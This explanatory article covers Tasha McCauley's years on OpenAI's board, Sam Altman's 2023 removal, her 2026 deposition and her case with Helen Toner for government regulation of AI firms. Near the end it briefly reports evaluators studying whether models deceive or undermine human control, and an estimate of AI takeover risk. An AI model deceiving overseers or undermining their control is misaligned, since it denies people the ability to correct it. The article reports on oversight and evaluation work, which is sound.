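# Tasha McCauley's case for outside regulation of AI companies

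## What happened while Tasha McCauley was on OpenAI's board?

Tasha McCauley is a technology entrepreneur who sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, from November 2018 to November 2023. She is a former chief executive of GeoSim Systems and a co-founder of Fellow Robots. In November 2023 she and three other directors voted to remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back in the job five days later. Her small public record since then consists mainly of a May 2024 article in The Economist, written with her fellow director Helen Toner, and a sworn deposition that jurors watched in May 2026. In both she argued that governments must regulate AI companies. As of November 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit research organisation, lists her and Toner as directors on its *Team* page.

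McCauley's argument draws on her five years on the board of OpenAI, which had gone further than most companies in designing ways to govern itself. Self-governance here means that a company controls its own conduct through its board, internal safety reviews and policies, and no outside body can compel it to act differently.

### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a charity in December 2015 to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do at least most things people can do, benefits all of humanity. Altman testified that OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in donations in 2018 and got a little under half of that, according to Lopatto and Field's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (2026). He says a for-profit structure was the only way to find the money, according to Axios' *Altman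 and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

So OpenAI set up a business under the charity's control. By 2023 the charity controlled a for-profit company, which controlled the operating business, OpenAI Global. Employees and most investors held their stakes in OpenAI Global through a holding company, and Microsoft held its own minority stake. Investors could earn returns only up to a limit, hence the label "capped-profit".

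OpenAI's directors answered to its mission, and its investors had no vote on who they were. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) quotes at length from a filing by Musk's lawyers that gives the terms of Microsoft's $10 billion investment that year. Microsoft would take 49% of the profits and the charity 2% until outside investors had received $261 billion between them. Microsoft's own ceiling started at $60 billion and rose by 20% a year. This is an adversary's description of the contract, but it gives a sense of how much money depended on the board.

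On paper, the board had large powers. It chose the chief executive and could dismiss him, and a majority could remove any director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid to testify on nonprofit governance, told the jury that a charity's directors oversee its managers rather than manage it themselves. Piedmont Exedra reports that he considers picking and judging the chief executive among a board's most important duties.

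McCauley testified that she had joined the board "cautiously optimistic" about a structure she thought could resist investors, and that it worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the directors informed. She told the court that the directors' mandate was "to be able to oversee the for-profit underneath us". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* quotes her testimony that by late 2023 the directors no longer trusted the information they needed to do this.

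### What she described under oath

McCauley gave her deposition in 2025, and Musk's lawyers played parts of it to the jury in Oakland, California, on 7 May 2026. She described "buckets of concerns" about Altman: resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from OpenAI's senior leaders. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She also alleged that others at the company had begun to copy his behaviour, creating "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit", as quoted in The Verge's live coverage (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

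In the deposition, a lawyer asked McCauley about six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed to the decision to remove Altman. Most of her answers were just "yes", so the wording of the accusations is largely the lawyer's.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Altman had not told the board beforehand. Toner testified that she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). Shivon Zilis, who was also a director at the time and later testified at the trial, said the entire board had voiced extreme concern.

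The search for new directors had also stalled. The board had considered several AI safety researchers, and McCauley said the failure to add one, or any further independent members, had "exacerbated our concerns". Toner was harsher in her deposition, agreeing that Altman had been dragging his feet and recalling that he generally proposed people with a commercial startup background.

The incident that involved McCauley most directly concerned Toner's seat on the board. After Toner published a paper with some implied criticism of OpenAI's safety policy, Altman allegedly told Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director, that McCauley thought Toner should obviously leave the board. McCauley denied having said so. She knew firsthand what she had said, but she relied on others for what Altman had claimed.

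According to Toner, Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former congressman who had left the board and whom Altman expected to return to it. McCauley, Toner and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and the third independent director, told him it seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. The directors could stop a plan when they knew about it in time, and their complaint was about the things they learned late or by accident.

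### The Deployment Safety Board

The remaining three incidents all involved the Deployment Safety Board, a review panel for new AI models that was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. Microsoft (2023), in a document for the British government's AI Safety Summit, described it as a joint Microsoft-OpenAI body whose processes the two companies had established in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or a later deployment. Staff prepared files on the risks they had found and the steps they had taken, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As Microsoft noted, the companies did all this well before any regulation required it, so no law applied if someone skipped a review.

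Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's policy and AGI readiness teams, testified at the trial that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because later models would be more powerful. According to McCauley's deposition, the directors' complaint was that Altman had not told them about the deployment.

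A separate and graver charge concerns the safety review of a new model, which The New Yorker identified as GPT-4 Turbo. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model did not need to go before the Deployment Safety Board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that when asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". According to AI Directory's summary of the testimony, Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who headed the legal department, found that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and sent the model through the review anyway. McCauley was not a party to the exchange between Altman and Murati, but she confirmed that the false statement about the legal department was a factor in Altman's removal and said "we saw screenshots to that effect".

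Press accounts have mixed up the two stories. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley described a launch of GPT-4 Turbo in India. In the deposition, the lawyer asked about India and about the legal department in separate questions, and she said yes to both.

The third dispute was about three enhancements to GPT-4. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety panel had approved all three, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. McCauley confirmed that this was a factor too.

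None of the witnesses claimed that these lapses hurt anyone. Toner had already said in a December 2023 interview, which Fortune (2023) summarised, that the firing was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety. Trust and safety are more closely connected than that suggests, because a director who hears that a model has passed its safety review has no practical way to check, and a false report makes the review useless to the board.

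### 17 to 22 November 2023

By the autumn of 2023, three directors had left within the year. The six who remained were Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, so four votes made a majority. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. He then compiled evidence for the independent directors, and McCauley recalled that he gave her "dozens of pages of examples" of chaos and alleged lies. Sutskever confirmed in court that he had written a memo that attributed a "consistent pattern of lying" to Altman.

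On Friday 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned from the company the same day. Altman had five to ten minutes' notice. The public statement said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board and gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive.

The directors prepared their case against Altman far more thoroughly than they planned for the days after his removal. Under questioning, Toner acknowledged that the board had not given Altman or Brockman a chance to give their side, pulled their personnel files, or sought input from Microsoft or any other investor. Murati, whose complaints had helped lead to Altman's removal, wanted him back. She testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

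Investors began pressing for Altman's return within a day. McCauley testified that she and her colleagues heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup". On Sunday 19 November the two men came to OpenAI's offices for talks, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediating. The talks failed, and the board appointed Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as chief executive. The directors also discussed a merger with the rival AI company Anthropic, which Toner called "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", but Anthropic's chief executive declined.

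Nadella then offered Altman and Brockman a research group at Microsoft, with room for colleagues who wanted to follow. He testified that he had wanted to "hang onto the band" one way or another and had feared that they would found a competitor. The offer weakened the board's position because the staff now had somewhere to go. On 20 November, 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and later explained that he had thought OpenAI "would be destroyed" otherwise.

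Some of the 97% of staff who signed the letter surely did so because they supported Altman, but others had different reasons. Campbell signed because she feared that without Altman the employees would end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees also had money at stake, because the firing put in doubt a pending tender offer that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. In a tender offer, outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Messages among Altman, Nadella and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of buying out the employees' equity in a move to Microsoft at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares included. None of this shows how many people signed for each reason.

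The board gave way, and the parties announced a deal late on 21 November. Altman was chief executive again on 22 November. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out. McCauley said in her deposition that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial, because Altman had earlier proposed him as a director and, as she recalled, Taylor himself had mentioned that they had known each other for a long time.

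### Altman's answer and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May 2026, five days after the jury watched McCauley's testimony. When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. When Molo raised McCauley's allegation of a "toxic culture of lying", Altman answered that he did "not hear" her testimony, according to Futurism.

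Altman described the firing as a shock. He said the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post was "a terrible way to execute it". Of his dealings with the board he said, "I feel badly for the misunderstandings", which does not concede that he misled anyone. The directors had also been surprised to find that he personally owned OpenAI's startup fund, although he sat on the board as someone with no financial interest in the company. Altman testified that he had held the fund temporarily, for tax reasons, and never received any money from it.

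On 18 May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, outside limitation periods of two to three years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. OpenAI and Altman won on that ground, so the jurors made no finding on whether Altman had deceived his directors or whether they had been right to dismiss him. Those questions were also peripheral to Musk's claim, which was that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose for which he had given money. Lopatto, who watched McCauley's video testimony in the courtroom, thought that what she said about profit incentives had little to do with the donations. McCauley's account is sworn evidence. Murati supported it on the GPT-4 Turbo episode, Altman disputed it in general terms, and no court has ruled on whether it is true.

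## Why does she think AI companies cannot govern themselves, and what rules does she want?

McCauley and Toner began drawing public conclusions from these events two years before the trial. On 8 March 2024, OpenAI announced that Altman would rejoin its board and published a summary of the WilmerHale review. The lawyers had read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI, they found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board had led to the firing, and that the board had acted within its discretion but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" (quoted in Axios, *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI's board*, 2024). OpenAI did not release the full report.

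The two former directors responded the same day with a short statement on X, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in full in *OpenAI: The Board Expands*. They wrote that OpenAI's structure allowed the board to put the mission above everything else, "including business interests", and that they hoped the new board would do its job. They added that, as they had told the investigators, "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Mowshowitz took this to mean they had little faith in the new directors. He may be right, but in the statement they still looked to the board to hold OpenAI to its mission and did not mention regulation.

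Eleven weeks later they did. In the meantime Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's long-term safety team together, had left the company, and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

### The Economist article

The Economist published Toner and McCauley (2024), *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, on 26 May 2024. Both signed the article, which doesn't indicate who wrote which parts. They begin by asking whether private companies at the frontier of a revolutionary technology can serve both their shareholders and the wider world. They had joined the board hoping that OpenAI would show how, but now believed that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They do not claim that companies always put profit first, only that the public should not have to depend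 on companies resisting that pressure.

They write that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, because it had a charitable mission and a charity controlled its business. But they say that "unfortunately it didn't work."

Their explanation centres on Altman. They allege "long-standing patterns of behavior" that weakened the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols, according to DiBenedetto in *Former OpenAI execs call out the company's lack of transparency*. They also report that several senior leaders had privately accused him of cultivating "a toxic culture of lying" and of behaviour that could be called psychological abuse. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after Altman's firing, replied in The Economist four days later that they did "not accept the claims" about events at OpenAI and had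 found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. The post *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* includes the main passages of their reply and a commenter's objection that the dispute was about what Altman had told the old board, not the new one.

Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern* (2024) quotes Toner and McCauley's view that Altman's return to the board and the loss of senior safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance".

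The rest of the article is about government. The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation* (2024) paraphrases it in order. In its account, the article's authors reject a comparison with the early internet, point to older regulations that worked, propose some first measures and warn against writing them badly. They end optimistic about what AI could do for productivity and well-being, provided that governments balance market forces with prudent rules.

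### The argument in five steps

Stripped of the history, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A company's profit incentives can part from the public good.
2. When they do, the company's internal checks have no independent force to hold it back.
3. OpenAI was the company best placed to govern itself, and it failed.
4. Other companies should therefore not be expected to succeed.
5. So an outside authority must be able to make and enforce rules.

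McCauley and Toner's first-hand experience is narrower than their claim that AI companies cannot govern themselves. They came to distrust the chief executive, depended on reports of safety reviews that they could not check, and saw staff and investors undo their decision within five days. Their view that OpenAI was the company best placed to govern itself is a judgement, though a defensible one, since investors had no vote on its directors and could earn only capped returns.

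The role of profit is mostly inferred. It is clearest in the days after the firing, when employees had a share sale at stake and Microsoft was offering them jobs, and less clear in the earlier complaints. If Altman did misstate what the legal department had said about GPT-4 Turbo, he may have wanted a faster launch or he may have disliked being overseen, and neither director has shown which. WilmerHale concluded that the firing did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances, Axios reported. This fits the directors' account of a boss they could not trust, but it means their experience is better evidence that a board can be denied accurate information than that profit was the reason.

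Toner and McCauley generalise from OpenAI to other companies by arguing that if the company with the strongest safeguards failed, companies with weaker ones should do no better. This argument rests on a single example, and it works only if OpenAI failed for reasons that other companies share. The case for outside regulation also needs separate support, because the failure of internal checks does not prove that external ones would succeed. For that support, they appeal to the history of seat belts, safe milk and accessible buildings.

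They acknowledge genuine private efforts to develop AI responsibly, according to The Digital Speaker's paraphrase. But they argue that even with the best intentions, self-regulation without outside oversight "will end up unenforceable", as DiBenedetto quotes them.

A rule is "unenforceable" when nobody except those it binds can punish a breach. OpenAI and Microsoft had set the thresholds for their own safety reviews, and nobody outside the two companies could penalise them for skipping one. The strongest sanction OpenAI's directors had was to dismiss the chief executive, and three of the four who used it lost their seats. Even a company that sincerely adopts a safety rule can drop it when a competitor is about to launch first or a new chief executive takes over. The WilmerHale review had the same weakness, because OpenAI's new board commissioned it, received the findings and decided how much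 of them to publish. The two former directors could not make the board publish more.

### The comparison with the early internet

In the spring of 2024, some investors and lawmakers in Washington wanted the government to treat AI as it had treated the internet in the 1990s. The first of the Clinton administration's five principles for online commerce was "The private sector should lead", and it told governments to encourage industry to regulate itself where possible. *How Tech Regulatory Approaches Have Changed and Not for the Better*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, sets out those principles and describes policymakers' move away from them as a change for the worse.

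Toner and McCauley call the analogy to the internet misleading because people who praise the internet's rapid growth under light rules leave out the harm. According to The Digital Speaker, they think the lack of early regulation worsened misinformation, the exploitation and abuse of children online, and a mental health crisis among young people.

The harms they list show that the hands-off approach was not an unmixed success, but they don't show that early rules would have prevented those harms. Nobody can observe how the internet would have developed under stricter laws in the 1990s, and many of the harms came with social media, which legislators in 1997 could hardly have foreseen. Defenders of light regulation can also reply that early rules might have blocked useful services along with harmful ones.

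Seat belts and milk make a better case for regulation in general, but AI's risks are harder to assess. Regulators knew how people died in car crashes and could test whether a seat belt held. They have no such settled test for a frontier model, and much of the evidence about its risks is inside the company that built it. That is a good reason to begin with rules about information, as Toner and McCauley do.

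### Transparency and incident tracking

They name two measures meant to show governments how advanced AI is progressing. Transparency requirements would make AI companies disclose information to government, and incident tracking would record cases in which AI causes or nearly causes serious harm.

Toner had already made similar proposals on her own. In a TED talk on 16 April 2024, she called for AI failures to be reported the way plane crashes are, and said that companies should have to "share information about what they're building", according to PYMNTS. McCauley has no comparable proposal of her own on the public record, so the specifics may well be Toner's, although McCauley put her name to them.

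Both ideas fit the problem the directors had in 2023. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes Toner describing the chief executive as the board's "main source of information about the company". ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup* reports her allegation that Altman repeatedly gave the directors inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI responded by pointing to the WilmerHale findings on the board's motives.

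Suppose that in 2023 the law had required OpenAI to tell an agency which models had gone through a safety review and what the reviewers had found. Staff would have had to prepare a written record, and executives would have risked a penalty for falsifying it. The directors could then have settled the dispute over the three GPT-4 enhancements by asking for a copy. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers from GovAI and Google DeepMind, make a broader case for this kind of reporting. They argue that developers hold much of the information about the risks of their systems. If developers shared the safety-critical parts with government, industry and civil society, the researchers expect that all of them would see new dangers sooner and that developers would make better decisions.

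Incident tracking would help after a product is in use. Directors could learn of a serious failure from an incident register instead of waiting for the chief executive to mention it, and officials could spot a fault that recurs at several companies. What the register recorded would depend on how it defined an incident. Microsoft's early release of GPT-4 in India, for example, would have been included only if the definition covered skipped reviews as well as actual harms.

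Some of the board's grievances fall outside both measures. Taylor and Summers point out that OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months, so a requirement to report new models might not have led OpenAI to file anything before the launch. The directors also would not have learned through any AI law that Altman owned OpenAI's startup fund, or what he was saying privately about Toner's seat.

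Toner and McCauley's proposals also don't match their conclusion that someone outside the company must be able to enforce rules, because the only rules they name would require companies to disclose information. The old board acted on the information it had but could not make its decision last. An agency that received reports but could not order a company to do anything might be in much the same position.

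The article does not explain how such an agency would work. It does not say whether the regulator should be new or existing, or what the penalties should be, although McCauley and her co-author object to self-regulation because nobody can enforce it. They worry about burdening smaller firms and about leading companies shaping the rules for their own benefit. This suggests that they would exempt some developers, but they do not say which ones. They also do not say whether a company should need a licence before it trains or releases a powerful model.

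Others have since proposed more specific rules. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, now wants an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which oversees aircraft safety in the United States. Under his proposal, frontier models would have to pass technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse a release. California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a deployment, according to Just Security (2026). OpenAI has moved towards its former directors' position. Its *AI policy window* calls for mandatory national safety requirements, including clear rules on reporting incidents.

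### What McCauley adds on her own

McCauley's deposition is the only place where she has publicly argued for regulation in words that are hers alone. In TechCrunch's paraphrase, published on 7 May 2026, she saw OpenAI's failure to govern itself as grounds for governments to regulate advanced AI more strongly. TechCrunch quoted her directly on what happens if everything comes down to one chief executive: "we have the public good at stake, that's very suboptimal."

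McCauley testified that the directors were increasingly unsure whether they had meaningful oversight of the business, at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). On this view, a weakness in oversight that had done little damage in 2023 could do much more once the models were more capable.

She proposed no new rules in the testimony that reporters quoted, though Musk's lawyers chose which parts of her deposition the jury saw. But her remark about one chief executive gives a reason for regulation that does not depend on profit. The joint article blames financial incentives, so someone could reply that a company with a better structure or a more candid leader might resist them. McCauley's objection would still apply to that company if one person made the decisions and no one outside the company could overrule them.

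## Was the failure at OpenAI a flaw in self-governance or in one company?

McCauley and Toner draw a general lesson from one company, so a critic can accept their argument about profit and still doubt that OpenAI proves it. Altman may not have deceived anyone, or the directors may have bungled his removal. Another company might build stronger checks, and a regulator might also fail, for different reasons.

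### Whose account of the firing is right?

Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers replied to McCauley and Toner in The Economist on 30 May 2024, relying mainly on the WilmerHale review. They had chaired the special committee that hired the law firm in December 2023. They wrote that both women had given the lawyers ample input, and that the findings ruled out AI safety concerns as a reason Altman had to be replaced.

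In *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that nobody had made that claim. The old board had said it fired Altman over his lack of candour, not over a safety emergency. Taylor and Summers quoted WilmerHale's list of things the firing was not about, but Marcus complained that they left out its finding of a breakdown in trust. Mowshowitz similarly noted that a separate statement by Taylor that week did not dispute any of Toner's specific claims.

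Parts of the review favour the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public announcement accurately gave their reasons, and Taylor told reporters that they had acted in good faith, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024). Their sincerity doesn't make them right about Altman. His defenders can argue that if the lawyers had found outright lies, they would hardly have written that his conduct did not require removal. Marcus infers instead that Altman must have done something to cause the distrust, since OpenAI did not call it imaginary. Both sides infer a lot from a few paragraphs. The full report might have settled the matter, and The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* notes that Toner criticised OpenAI for not publishing it.

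The case for regulation does not depend entirely on whether Altman misled the directors. If he did, a chief executive defeated his board's oversight. If he was honest, the directors dismissed him because they could not check what he told them. Self-governance failed in either case, although in the second the directors deserve much more of the blame and the profit motive much less.

Taylor and Summers agreed with McCauley and Toner that AI needs effective regulation, Kachwala reports in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. They did not defend self-governance either.

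### A badly handled firing

WilmerHale also criticised the directors for acting hastily and for omissions, such as not hearing Altman's side, that Toner later acknowledged under questioning. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the directors meant well but the problems were not serious enough to justify firing Altman. Even if they had been, he said, the board owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation. The directors had dozens of pages of examples from Sutskever and published none of them.

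A fuller explanation might have kept Murati and Sutskever on the board's side. If both had publicly stood by the decision, employees would have heard the case against Altman from people they worked with.

An explanation seems less likely to have changed the financial interests. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by the law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025), quotes the staff letter at length. The signatories wrote that the directors "did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" and that Microsoft had assured the staff of jobs for everyone. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Will Hurd and Taylor, the eventual chairman. An investor who fully believed the board's case would still have lost money if the staff had left, and so would an employee waiting to sell shares.

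Poor execution therefore explains the speed of the board's defeat better than it explains the board's vulnerability. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could use it only if they persuaded staff and investors over a weekend, and many of them had a stake in the outcome. Eleven days after the firing, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) argued in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that if society wants to slow the rollout of AI, it will need top-down government regulation.

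A public agency would need a sound process too. If it shut down a product with ten minutes' notice and no stated reasons, it would probably lose in court. But the company's employees could not reverse the agency's decision by threatening to work for Microsoft.

### Could a company build stronger checks?

OpenAI's 2023 design had gaps that a company could close without a new law, and the new board closed some of them. In March 2024 OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous whistleblower hotline. The hotline would have given staff with complaints like Murati's a formal route around the chief executive. On 28 May, two days after McCauley and Toner's article appeared, OpenAI said it had formed a safety and security committee led by directors.

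A committee of directors still depends on what the staff below it report. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) traces the path of a safety warning through OpenAI as it was then organised. A Preparedness Team looked for dangerous abilities in new models, such as skill at cyberattacks, and reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send the case to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. Neither the team nor the group had any protection against dismissal. If the team saw a danger and the group disagreed, the group could recommend doing nothing. The board was supposed to check the chief executive, but it got its information from people he had chosen.

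Caputo bases the remedy on American independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, a president can remove them only for a legal cause, and the bank funds itself with interest from its own securities instead of money from Congress. An AI company's board would approve appointments to the safety bodies, which would report directly to the board. Their members would be protected against removal and paid from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth.

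These changes would have helped with many of McCauley's complaints. A protected member of the Deployment Safety Board could have told the directors about the early launch in India without fearing for their job. The changes would not have protected the directors, who lost their seats even though Altman had no legal power to dismiss them. Caputo accepts that some outside regulation would still be necessary.

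Fan and Nguyen propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They model it on the audit, pay and nominating committees of publicly traded companies. The committee would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, call for periodic audits and hold management accountable for the results.

A legislature would impose the committee, so a company could not abolish it when it became inconvenient. Relying on a legislature already concedes part of McCauley's argument. The proposal's weak point is its trust in independent directors. OpenAI had three in November 2023, and two of them lost their seats despite their independence.

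### Who can overrule the overseers in 2026?

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said that its charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, would appoint the for-profit company's directors and could replace them. On paper, this is much like the control the charity had in 2023. The restructuring also ended the cap on investors' returns, so the financial pressure on the board may well be greater now.

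The more important change concerns safety. The charity's Safety and Security Committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the committee and the charity's board. He helped develop a central method for training language models at OpenAI, left in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten the people who build them.

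Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He thinks reducing it that far would take coordination within and between countries, though developers could do a lot by themselves. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that in November Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% and said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now".

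While serving as a director, Christiano has gone much further in public than Toner did before Altman allegedly tried to push her out. That suggests a more tolerant company, but tolerance doesn't give directors legal protection. If a majority of the directors can still remove a colleague without warning, as in 2023, the committee's members keep their veto only as long as most of the board wants them there. Christiano is free to publish his opinions, but he may not be free to disclose what he learns about a particular model, because directors normally owe their organisation confidentiality. Before the restructuring went ahead, OpenAI agreed the committee's role with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, and that should make the committee harder for the board to abolish.

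Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside researchers into their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had much the same access as employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

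Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outsiders the same level of access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors publish their own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control of themselves or their successors. They have "scoped rules of access", so they can see only what OpenAI has agreed to show them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception.

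In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but he welcomed the pilots and praised the choice of assessors, since nobody had forced OpenAI to admit them. By 4 December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed its project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could leave Apollo unable to say whether the models can act against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

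The public learned of this within three weeks because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits on its work, whereas the details behind Altman's firing took months or years to come out. So the new arrangements do improve the flow of information.

These arrangements do much less about enforcement, because the assessors cannot dismiss anyone or stop a release. OpenAI's pilots will lapse unless the company agrees to extend them. Anthropic's arrangement is more generous, but it also depends on the company's consent. Bank examiners differ in this respect, because a bank cannot remove them.

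### Regulators can fail too

An outside authority can also end up serving the companies it regulates. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as occurring when industry's influence on policymakers results in a policy that goes against the public interest. Lobbying that leads to a good policy therefore does not count as capture.

They identified 15 channels of influence and interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy from universities, government and civil society. These were the four channels that came up most often:

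| Channel | How it works | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer the debate towards some problems and away from others, or set the default standards | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators directly | 13 of 17 |
| Academic capture | Companies shape research agendas or promote particular researchers, who may then influence officials | 10 of 17 |
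| Information management | Companies choose what officials get to know | 9 of 17 |

McCauley should recognise the risk that a company will control what its regulator learns, because she accuses Altman of doing much the same to his own board. A company that can keep information from its directors can probably keep it from an agency that has fewer experts and nobody inside the company.

In the classic theory of capture, established companies ask for strict rules, such as licences, because newcomers cannot afford to comply. The experts, however, worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stress some goals while neglecting others. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of this is, but they suggest that blocking regulation does not prevent capture, since a company that defeats a needed law has also captured policy.

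The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more worried about the classic kind of regulatory capture. It uses economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that could both favor a ban on alcohol sales, bootleggers for profit and Baptists on principle. In AI, sincere safety advocates would be the Baptists, who make strict rules respectable, and the leading companies would be the bootleggers, who shape the details to raise their rivals' costs. A suspicious reader could see this in OpenAI's request for more regulation from California, which Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in August (*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

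R Street would rather let private bodies compete to set standards, as insurers and credit-rating agencies do in other markets. A body that vouched for unsafe models would lose its reputation and then its customers. But before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed, and the banks selling those securities paid for the ratings. Competition can reward the most lenient reviewer when companies choose who reviews them.

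McCauley and Toner anticipated the danger of capture. In their article they tell policymakers to act independently of the leading AI companies and to look out for loopholes and for rules that shield early leaders from competition, but they don't say how. The measures they propose first still offer some protection, because disclosure rules cost companies less than licensing and so keep fewer newcomers out, especially if small developers are exempt. Wei and colleagues themselves recommend reporting requirements, so that officials can verify what companies tell them. They also want governments to hire more technical staff of their own and to fund research that does not depend on industry money.

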